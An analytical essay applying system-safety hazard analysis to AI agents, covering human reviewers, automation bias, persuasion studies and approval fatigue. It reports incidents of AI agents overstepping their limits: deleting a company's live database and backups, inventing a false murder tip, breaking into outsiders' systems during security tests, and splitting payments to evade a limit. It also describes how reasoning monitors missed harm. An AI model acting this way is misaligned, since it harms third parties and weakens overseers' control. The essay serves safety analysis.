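*Engineering a Safer World* argues for starting with the larger system because engineers can work down from its hazards to those of its parts, but not up from the parts. For example, studying an automatic door alone could show that it is dangerous for the door to close on somebody, but not that it is dangerous for a train door to open between stations. Likewise, an analyst who starts from the hazard of money going to an unverified account can work out that the program must not display such an account, while one who starts from the program's text might check only whether it copies account numbers correctly.

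But a wider boundary is not always better. Carlucci and colleagues limit their analysis to the company, although they recognise that society could suffer far greater losses. They argue that combining the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. They also say that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same sources. The method still depends on these judgements, but it makes them visible so that others can check them.

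The premise that users are outside the system therefore holds only for some designers. A firm that sells the suggesting version to a thousand companies does not choose or train their clerks, so it has reason to place them outside the system. But the firm can still influence what clerks decide, for instance by designing the screen to show recently changed accounts in red. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts over which designers have *some* control, so the firm cannot leave the clerks out of its analysis entirely.

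### What changes on the wider boundary

Even if the hazard stays the same, moving from advising to acting changes which controller can cause it. In the suggesting and preparing versions, only the clerk can issue the command that sends money, though an error by the program could lead the clerk to send it to the wrong place. In the paying version, the program can issue that command itself.

An AI system can be both a controller and a process that somebody else controls, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paying version is both, since the company's staff instruct it and it instructs the bank. A rule that clerks must phone the supplier before approving a new account can prevent wrong payments in the suggesting and preparing versions. It has no effect in the paying version, where no clerk approves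 anything, so the designers need to build an equivalent check into the software.

The two versions also differ in the smallest boundary that contains the hazard, which is the smallest group of parts that can turn a program error into a wrong payment while everything outside the group works normally. When the program only suggests payments, the group is the program, the clerk and the company's bank account, but when the program pays directly, the clerk is no longer part of it. If there is a payment hold, the group includes that too, because a wrong payment gets through only when the hold fails to stop it.

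An analyst cannot change this result by drawing the boundary differently, because whether the program can send money without the clerk depends on its passwords and permissions, which anyone with access to the bank's settings can check. The analyst still has to judge what it means for the bank to work normally. If the bank compares the name on each payment with the name on the account, that check belongs in the group too.

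The objection does not hold for acting systems, because any boundary that encloses the program and the account it controls also encloses the wrong payment. Even if an analyst draws the boundary around the language model alone and calls a payment command bad output, the only safeguards between that output and the loss are programs that execute any command the model outputs, and the designers chose to connect them. Since the designers can prevent the wrong payment, that state belongs on their list of hazards.

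Some engineers already leave the hazard unchanged and record separately whether the software advises or acts. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for American military equipment, grades software by how much control it has over hardware. It combines that grade with the severity of the possible accident to set how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. The U.S. Air Force (2026) still uses these grades in a supplement for one of its test centres.

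The standard is about hardware, but its grades fit the payment program fairly well. The table is based on an assumed loss of $1 million to $10 million, which is "critical" under the standard.

| Version of the program | Closest grade of software control | What engineers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Influential: informs an operator's decision | Test for safety |
| Preparing | Redundant fault tolerant: somebody else must complete the command | Test for safety in depth; analyse the requirements and architecture |
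| Paying, with a hold | Semi-autonomous: issues commands, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | All of the above, and analyse the design |
| Paying, without a hold | Autonomous: issues commands that nothing can reliably stop in time | All of the above, and analyse the code |

The preparing version fits its grade only if the company has other independent checks besides the clerk, because the standard requires more than one. If the loss would be below $100,000, with no serious injury or environmental damage, the standard calls for the same basic testing in all four rows.

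The Department of Defense grades software this way partly because the probability that software will fail is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. That is also a reason to be careful with the 0.2% figure in the payment example. A real company might not know its program's error rate, which could change when thieves try something new, but it would still know whether the program can send money by itself.

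The grades sometimes rank advice as high as action. Software that displays a warning counts as semi-autonomous if an operator must respond immediately with a set action and a missing or late warning would let the accident happen. The operator then has little to decide, so safety depends heavily on the software even though a person takes the last step.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, uses "hazard" differently, to mean the impact that follows a failure, such as a data breach. That is closer to what STPA calls a loss. The framework defines a capability as an action the system can carry out autonomously and gives making payments as an example, so software that goes from suggesting to paying has gained a new capability. A company using this framework would add that capability's risks to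 its register and look for matching controls, so it could reach much the same result by a different method.

### Advice that does harm by itself

The argument also assumes that an advisory system leads to a loss only through a user's decision, which is false when the system discloses a secret. Suppose a clerk asks the suggesting version why a payment is late, and the answer mentions that a colleague's wages are going to a debt collector. The colleague has lost some privacy as soon as the clerk reads the answer.

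One hazard of this kind in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) is that an agent "transmits sensitive data to external entities", and the corresponding safety constraint is that it must not do so. Both statements would apply equally well to a chatbot with no tools, if the person reading its reply has no right to the data. Doshi and colleagues' rule for the calendar agent, that an email must leave out anything private to its recipient, could also apply to a chatbot's replies.

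One could still call the disclosure bad output, in line with the argument, but it may be bad only because of who reads it. The answer about the colleague's wages could be accurate, relevant and clearly written, and it would be proper for the payroll manager to read. An analyst who took "bad output" to mean wrong recommendations would miss the disclosure.

For an advisory system, the analyst can ask whether a loss would still occur if the reader did nothing more. A clerk who sees the wrong account number and closes the window has cost the company no money, but one who has read about a colleague's debts still knows about them after closing the window.

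## When a person in between prevents harm

The clerk in the payment example caught 90% of the program's errors, but that figure was an assumption, and some reviewers in experiments have caught far fewer. In a brief on AI in healthcare, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that keeping a person in the loop relies on that person reviewing effectively and consistently, which doesn't always happen.

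Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that, for many chatbot risks, a faulty system can do harm only to the extent that it persuades people to accept its conclusions or act on them. How much protection this gives depends on how often people accept bad advice.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software proposes drug doses for hospital patients, and a pharmacist reviews each one. To stop a dangerous dose, the pharmacist needs five things:

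- **Independent information.** The pharmacist can look up the patient's weight and kidney tests without relying on the software's summary.
- **Competence.** The pharmacist knows roughly what dose such a patient should get.
- **Time.** There are a few minutes to check before the next request arrives.
- **Authority to refuse.** The pharmacist can stop the dose without asking somebody who wants it to go ahead.
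- **A reason to care.** The pharmacist would have to answer for an overdose, or simply doesn't want to hurt anyone. A reviewer whose pay depends on the number of approvals has a reason not to look closely.

A person in between needs time, information and the power to refuse, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Extra time is little use to a pharmacist who can't see the patient's records, and a pharmacist who spots a dosing error but has no power to refuse the prescription can't prevent the overdose.

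Independent information is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the software misreads a weight of 48 kg as 84 kg, proposes a dose that would suit an 84 kg patient, and displays the misread weight and the dose. The pharmacist sees that the two match and approves. The pharmacist can catch a calculation error this way but not the misread weight, because the pharmacist's process model now contains the same false value as the software's.

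Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people can't find out whether an assistant is right. In their experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, before answering again. A reliable version of the model always argued for the correct answer, and an unreliable version always argued for the wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to trust the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference the researchers do not regard as real.

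The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, which is no better than guessing between the two options. The participants therefore lacked competence as well as independent information. A specialist might do better, but people often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer.

Even an expert may lack the information needed to prevent harm. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) imagines a coding agent that finds instructions to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches sends all the data it can reach to an attacker. Willison doubts that any automated check could prevent this. A person who saw only the command would have much the same difficulty, and would need to find out who published the program and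 what it does.

Asking the system to explain itself is not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently make people better at rejecting wrong advice and can increase their trust in it. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Another approach is to have the person reach a view before seeing the system's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues used this arrangement in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The AI's errors cannot influence the clinician's initial judgement, though the clinician may still abandon it afterwards. The clinician also has to do the whole assessment, so the system saves less work.

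### Automation bias

People may accept a system's recommendation even when they have the knowledge and information to reject it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them.

The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for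 moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

These results show why a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection the reviewer provides. If a system makes errors at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the rate of errors that get through is:

*e* × (1 − *c*)

The value of *c* has to be estimated from cases where the system is wrong. Suppose a system errs on 5% of mammograms. A hospital that knew only that its inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time might expect 5% × 0.2 = 1% of mammograms to end up with a wrong rating because of the system. If those radiologists catch only 20% of the system's errors, the true figure is 5% × 0.8 = 4%.

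The review cautions against applying the radiologists' figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. The product's suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors who took part had each received 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

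Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

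The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the average also includes the three cases where the recommendation was correct. But both groups had the model's help, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

The doctors also prevented some errors. They were right in about three-quarters of the cases, whereas software that recorded the model's recommendation would have been right in at most half, assuming each inserted error replaced the correct diagnosis. The doctors had references, some competence and about twelve minutes per case, and they could ignore the model.

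### Persuasion

A system can also argue for its output. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could earn cash prizes. In a separate test, a model raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

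The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching.

Chatbots can also persuade people to make bad choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice.

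True claims do not reliably have an advantage over false ones either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. However, a later correction reversed the rise, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

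In all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to talk to a persuasive system. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was unmodified, and the other quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. These arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Some users of the unmodified chatbot also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the persuasive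 power found in studies has not appeared in the real world.

That is less reassuring for reviewers, who have to read what the system proposes and often its reasons. Unlike a voter, who can close the conversation, a pharmacist has to deal with the request. None of these experiments tested people who approve an agent's actions, and opinions about policy may be easier to change than a judgement about a dose. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about length suggests that limiting how much the system can write in support of its own request would be an easy precaution.

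### Deciding, approving and watching

A person can stand between a system and its effects in three ways. A person who decides starts from the problem and treats the system's output as one source among others. A person who approves starts from a particular action and accepts or refuses it. A person who watches lets the system act and can interrupt it. Under the test used earlier, the system is advisory if a person decides or approves, and acting if a person only watches.

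| | Deciding | Approving each action | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The system carries on |
| How speed weakens it | Pressure for a quick answer leaves no time to look beyond the advice | The system is always waiting, so checking properly holds up the work | The action may be over before the person can react |
| How volume weakens it | The person adopts the advice without considering alternatives | Approving becomes a habit | The person can't follow everything that happens |

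The best data on approval come from Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the article Willison was commenting on, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes what the agent will do and how, so a user can compare it with other ways of doing the job, which makes reviewing a plan closer to deciding.

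To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. At one point in each session, the request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewing many requests in a row therefore seems to make people less likely to stop a dangerous command, though they missed most of them even early on.

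The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had less reason to care than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for approval by default on most subscription plans. Since August 2026, new sessions on those plans have instead used software to check each command, unless the user chose another setting.

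Frequent approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned approvals off or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

Some of these people watch the agent work instead of approving each action. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its stretches of work and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it run without approvals. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure the mistakes people missed.

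Watching an agent works best for mistakes that develop slowly. If a coding agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a programmer who glances at the screen can stop it and lose little. But the programmer can't take back an email the agent has already sent. Longer tasks are also harder to supervise step by step. Across Anthropic's customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

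An agent can make too many requests for even a conscientious person to review properly. If it makes 300 requests in an eight-hour day, a person who does nothing else has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough time to read a command, but it is often too little to find out whether the command is safe.

### Whether removing a weak reviewer matters

A sceptic could argue that taking the person out changes less than safety engineers suppose, because the person was never much of a barrier. Removing a reviewer who catches a share *c* of the errors multiplies the number that get through by:

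1 / (1 − *c*)

At the clerk's assumed catch rate of 90%, removing the reviewer lets through ten times as many errors, but at the testers' rate of 13.6%, it lets through only 16% more. A weak reviewer can even make things worse if the company relies on a check that catches little, or blames the reviewer for missing something nobody could have caught.

Software may also be a better check than a person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only 6 that the software missed. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* contends that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. This can happen if people overrule the system's correct outputs more often than they correct its wrong ones.

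This argument is strong for the kind of command Anthropic planted, which anyone could recognise as dangerous from its text. It is weaker for a command that is dangerous only because of information the system lacks. Suppose an agent asks to delete an old folder, and the user remembers that it holds the only copy of some family photographs. The command looks the same as any other deletion, so software is unlikely to block it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

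Even an inattentive reviewer slows the system down. The formula above leaves this out because it treats every error as separate. Suppose a faulty program prepares 500 copies of the same wrong email. A person approving them one at a time might let the first 20 through before noticing the pattern, whereas a program with no reviewer could send all 500 within seconds. The delay also leaves time for a warning to arrive, such as a phone call from the first recipient.

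A person can also refuse for reasons that nobody wrote into the system. An employee whose software proposes shredding old files may know that a court has asked for them, or may think that shredding them is wrong. Even someone who rarely refuses can prevent a serious loss if one of those refusals stops a harmful action.

Removing the reviewer therefore probably changes little when the actions are small and separate and the danger is visible in the command itself. It changes more when safety depends on knowledge that only the person has, or when one fault can repeat many times. For the small, separate actions, replacing the person with a good automatic check may well reduce the number of losses. Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more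 independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

### Asking less often

Selective confirmation is a compromise in which a person reviews only some of the actions. Doshi and colleagues, who designed the calendar agent's rules, warn that users become habituated to confirmation requests when there are too many. They would interrupt the user only when the decision might lead to a real loss. For instance, the agent could email colleagues freely but have to ask before writing to anyone outside the company. It might also have to ask when the software has labeled a piece of information as possibly private.

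*The Interposition Problem* (2026), a post by Stefano Valente on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion forum, suggests criteria for when an agent should ask a person for approval. They include whether the action can be undone, how serious its consequences are and whether there is time for a proper review. By these criteria, an agent could save a draft without asking but not sign a contract. When there is no time for review, such as when a valve must close within a second, designers need an automatic safeguard instead of an approval step.

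Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but an agent that chooses when to ask may not ask when it is wrong but confident. The separate software that Doshi and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, though it would not ask about a medical appointment that somebody had labelled as public.

An agent could also get around a rule that requires approval only for large actions by splitting a payment into smaller ones, much as the simulated banking agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment split a transfer to stay within a limit. The rule therefore has to count related actions together. Having users approve a whole plan would help, and they seem to examine plans more closely, but something must then check that the agent's commands still match the plan.

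Sending reviewers fewer requests will not be enough unless the requests are also better. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many requests had worn them down. A useful request would give the reviewer something to check against a separate source. For the misread weight of 84 kg, the request could show the pharmacist the nurse's original record beside the proposed dose. The hospital could then test this by occasionally inserting a wrong dose, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a patient, and counting how often the pharmacist refuses it.

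## Where the boundary lies when an agent uses other people's systems

The payment program moved money out of an account that belonged to the company using it, but many agents change things that belong to other people. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a hotel booking by one day, and the agent cancels it instead. The hotel's database now has no reservation for the traveller. The hotel owns that database and a hosting company may run it, but neither has ever dealt with the company that made the agent.

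An analyst listing the agent's hazards has to decide whether the hotel's database is part of the system. If it is, the missing reservation is a hazard that the agent's designers should prevent. If it isn't, the analyst may list only "the agent sends a wrong command". That entry resembles the bad output of an advisory system, even though no person checks the command before it takes effect.

### Ownership, permission and effect

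An analyst who draws the boundary by ownership includes only what one organisation owns or runs. For the agent's maker, this means the model, the software around it and the servers they run on. This boundary is easy to find, because contracts and invoices record it, and it contains the parts the organisation can redesign without asking anyone. But all of a booking agent's useful effects, and nearly all of its harmful ones, occur outside it.

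A boundary drawn by permission also includes everything the agent can access with its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer accepts as proof of authority. If the agent has the traveller's login, the boundary includes the traveller's booking but not other guests' bookings. An analyst can check this boundary by testing what each credential allows. The boundary also moves whenever somebody issues or cancels a credential, which is convenient because the possible hazards change then too.

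A boundary drawn by effect includes every state that the agent's commands can bring about, whoever owns the thing that changes. It includes the missing reservation, and perhaps also the hotel's sale of the room to another guest, the traveller's night in a railway station and the meeting the traveller sleeps through the next morning. Effects have no natural end, and an analysis that follows them too far becomes useless, so Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around one AI company.

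A workable place to draw the boundary is at the next decision by a person. This is the same test that separates acting from advising, applied here to the later effects of an action. The loss of the reservation falls inside the boundary because it happens without anyone else deciding anything. The sale of the room falls outside if a hotel clerk decides on it, but inside if the hotel's website resells empty rooms automatically.

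### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway. The AI Incident Database's entry on the incident, *Jer Crane*, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent's task involved only a separate copy of the software used to test changes.

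The harmful state was that PocketOS had neither its live data nor its recent backups. The rental businesses' reservations were in that database, so the businesses would suffer even if nobody made another decision.

It is harder to say who granted the access. According to techyes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026), the agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions of this kind. PocketOS had the token, but Railway had decided what such a token could do. Some details come from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence because a model's account of its past behaviour can be wrong.

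The deletion took nine seconds, so a programmer watching the screen would probably have been too late. Railway could have stopped it by delaying the command for a day or asking a person at PocketOS to confirm it. Earlier, PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere or used a token with fewer permissions, and Cursor could have required approval. Railway also had the most control over recovery. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data after joining the public discussion of Crane's post. PocketOS and its customers lost time and service, but apparently not the data.

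Four companies each owned part of the system involved in this accident: Anthropic owned the model, Cursor the agent, PocketOS the data and Railway the servers. If each had drawn the boundary of its analysis around what it owned, none would have covered the whole path from the model to the deleted database. Anthropic and Cursor would have seen a bad command leave their systems, while Railway would have seen a valid command arrive with a valid token.

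Drawing the boundary by permission works better, because the token could reach the live database. This works only if the analyst counts the credentials an agent could find as well as those it received for the task, and tests what they allow instead of relying on the company's memory. If an analyst had asked PocketOS what the agent could delete, the company would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

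### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the message, which described "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The model invented the sighting. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the page did not describe the killer.

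Claude submitted a false tip that no one had asked for. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, sign in to sites, open accounts or give out personal data. The model was also not to submit anything "destructive", but the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the case on 9 October, classifies it as submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

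The harmful state here was a false witness statement in the police records of a real homicide. Anthropic and the police had both granted the access. Anthropic had connected the test to the live web, and the police had opened their tip form to everyone because few people would submit tips if they needed a password. The police meant the form for witnesses, but nothing on the site restricted it to them.

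Taken literally, the permission rule fails in this case. The model needed no credential to use the police website, so an analyst who listed the model's credentials and what each could reach would have missed it. The rule could instead count everything the agent can reach, with or without a credential, but for an agent with open web access that includes every public form on the web. Nobody can examine all of these, though an analyst could list the kinds that deserve attention, such as forms that start an official process, spend money or publish a statement about somebody.

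Before the model submitted the form, Anthropic could have stopped it with an approval step or an automatic check. Afterwards, only the police could prevent further harm. A spam filter caught the email that would have announced the tip, and no officer read it. The tip never reached a human reviewer, although the police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage.

The command acted on the police records, but the resulting message would have worked as advice to act on a murder case if it had reached a detective. The detective would have been a human intermediary who had never agreed to check an AI system's work and had no way of knowing that there was any to check. The only obvious grounds for suspicion would have been the blank name and contact fields.

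Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its disclosure as minimal. Novaknown objects that the impact in Philadelphia was minimal because of the spam filter, not because of anything Anthropic had built. Both are right, because Anthropic is describing the losses that occurred and Novaknown is describing the hazard. The filter played the same role as the wind at the nuclear plant. Anthropic did not control it, and a police department with a different filter might have sent officers to look for someone who did not exist.

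Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. By then, the department's records had contained a false sighting for 81 days without anyone there knowing. The police called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. When an agent changes someone else's records, the owner may be the only one who can correct the error, but may not hear about it until everyone else involved already knows.

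EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that other tests by Anthropic led to 20 visa applications being filed through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them by the time they were discovered.

### Security tests with a live internet connection

Anthropic also tests how well its models can attack computer systems. In one kind of test, the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information from a target machine. The target exists only for the exercise, and the test environment normally has no connection to the internet, so a successful attack harms nobody.

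In four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, the environment did have a connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Anthropic described the results in a September 2026 assessment:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model later got into a security company's database.
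- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outsiders' systems, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In each case, the harmful state was that a model controlled a system whose owner had not agreed to the test. Nobody had intended to give the models a route to those systems. Anthropic had, however, deliberately switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have, as testers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

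Anthropic or its partner could have prevented all four by checking the connection beforehand. They also had far longer to step in than PocketOS did, because each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but they could use that time only if someone was watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

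Automatic monitoring would have caught much of this. When Anthropic later tried several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its newest live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which read the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the internet as a simulation and the monitors took this to mean that no real harm was occurring. Like the pharmacist who checked a dose against a misread weight, they relied on information from the system they were reviewing.

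Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a security evaluation and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Comparing the three boundaries

The table records whether each harmful state falls inside the system. Ownership depends on whose property the analyst starts from, so the ownership column is filled in from the standpoint of Anthropic, which developed the model in all three cases.

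| Harmful state | Ownership | Permission | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS has lost its live data and backups | Outside | Inside, if the analyst counts a token the agent could find | Inside |
| Police records contain a false sighting | Outside | Outside, because the form needs no credential | Inside |
| A model controls outsiders' systems | Outside | Outside when the test begins; inside once the model has gained access | Inside |

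Judging by effect gives the right answer in every row, but the comparison favors this approach because the effects are now known. Beforehand, an analyst has to imagine them. Someone planning a test on random web pages might think of accidental purchases, which Anthropic's instructions did exclude, but not of murder inquiries. Anthropic says it did not anticipate the cybersecurity incidents in its testing before release either. But an analyst can find and test a credential without imagining what an agent might do with it.

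Drawing the boundary by effect also seems to conflict with the requirement that designers be able to prevent a hazard. Anthropic can keep its own agents from adding false tips to police records, but it can't keep out the ones people send. The hazard should therefore be worded as "the agent puts a false statement into an official record", much as the hazards for the aircraft system TCAS cover only what TCAS causes or contributes to. This wording includes the state of someone else's property without making Anthropic responsible for everything that happens to that property.

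An analyst can then work backwards from each hazard to the permissions that would allow it. For PocketOS, the hazard would be a live database with no recoverable copy. The analyst would look for every credential that could cause this, including those in forgotten files, and every public route that needs no credential. Ownership is still useful after that, because it identifies who can make a change. Only Railway could add a delay to deletions on its servers, so anyone else who wanted one would have to ask Railway or choose a different host.

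Cursor and PocketOS can fairly include Railway's servers in their system boundaries, although neither can redesign them, because Leveson and Thomas ask only for some control. Both companies had some. Cursor could decide which commands its agent might send without approval, and PocketOS could decide which credentials to leave within the agent's reach. Even without those controls, a firm can choose not to connect its agent to a service.

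### What an agent is told and what it can reach

Every prompt in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents included the false statement that the model had no internet access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack or what it should do if it did have internet access.

Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network. A false claim can cause harm because it becomes part of the agent's process model, its picture of the system it is acting on. An agent told that it has no internet access has some reason to treat a real company's website as simulated. Anthropic believes that this contributed to the incidents.

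Instructions can leave something out, as the list for the random web pages left out forms. They can also depend on a word that needs judgement. A false tip to the police deletes nothing, so it is not obviously "destructive", though most police officers would probably say it is. And a model can break a complete and clear instruction because it misunderstands the website. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times the model submitted the form instead, which Anthropic explains by saying that it expected a further confirmation page.

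In Li and Zhao's notation, *A* is the authority that the user granted. Let *R* stand for the authority that the agent can actually use, given its credentials and connections. The dangerous commands are those that draw on authority in *R* but not in *A*:

*R* \ *A*

Instructions describe to the model what it is authorized to do (*A*), but they don't change what it is able to do (*R*). Cancelling an access token or closing a network connection shrinks *R*. At PocketOS, *A* covered the test copy of the software, but *R* also included the live database. If *R* lay entirely within *A*, the agent could not exceed its authority however badly it behaved.

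Designers can seldom restrict an agent to what it is entitled to do and still keep it useful. An agent that fills in forms must be able to submit some of them, and if it can book a table this way, it can also file a murder tip. An agent may also be able to reach systems it isn't entitled to use even when the people running it have made no mistake. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, while working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. The model could reach the data, but neither the researcher nor Anthropic had the authority to permit that access.

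Anthropic tested how much instructions and context affect what a model does with its access by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts with some of the evidence changed. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped of its own accord in the original incident, carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

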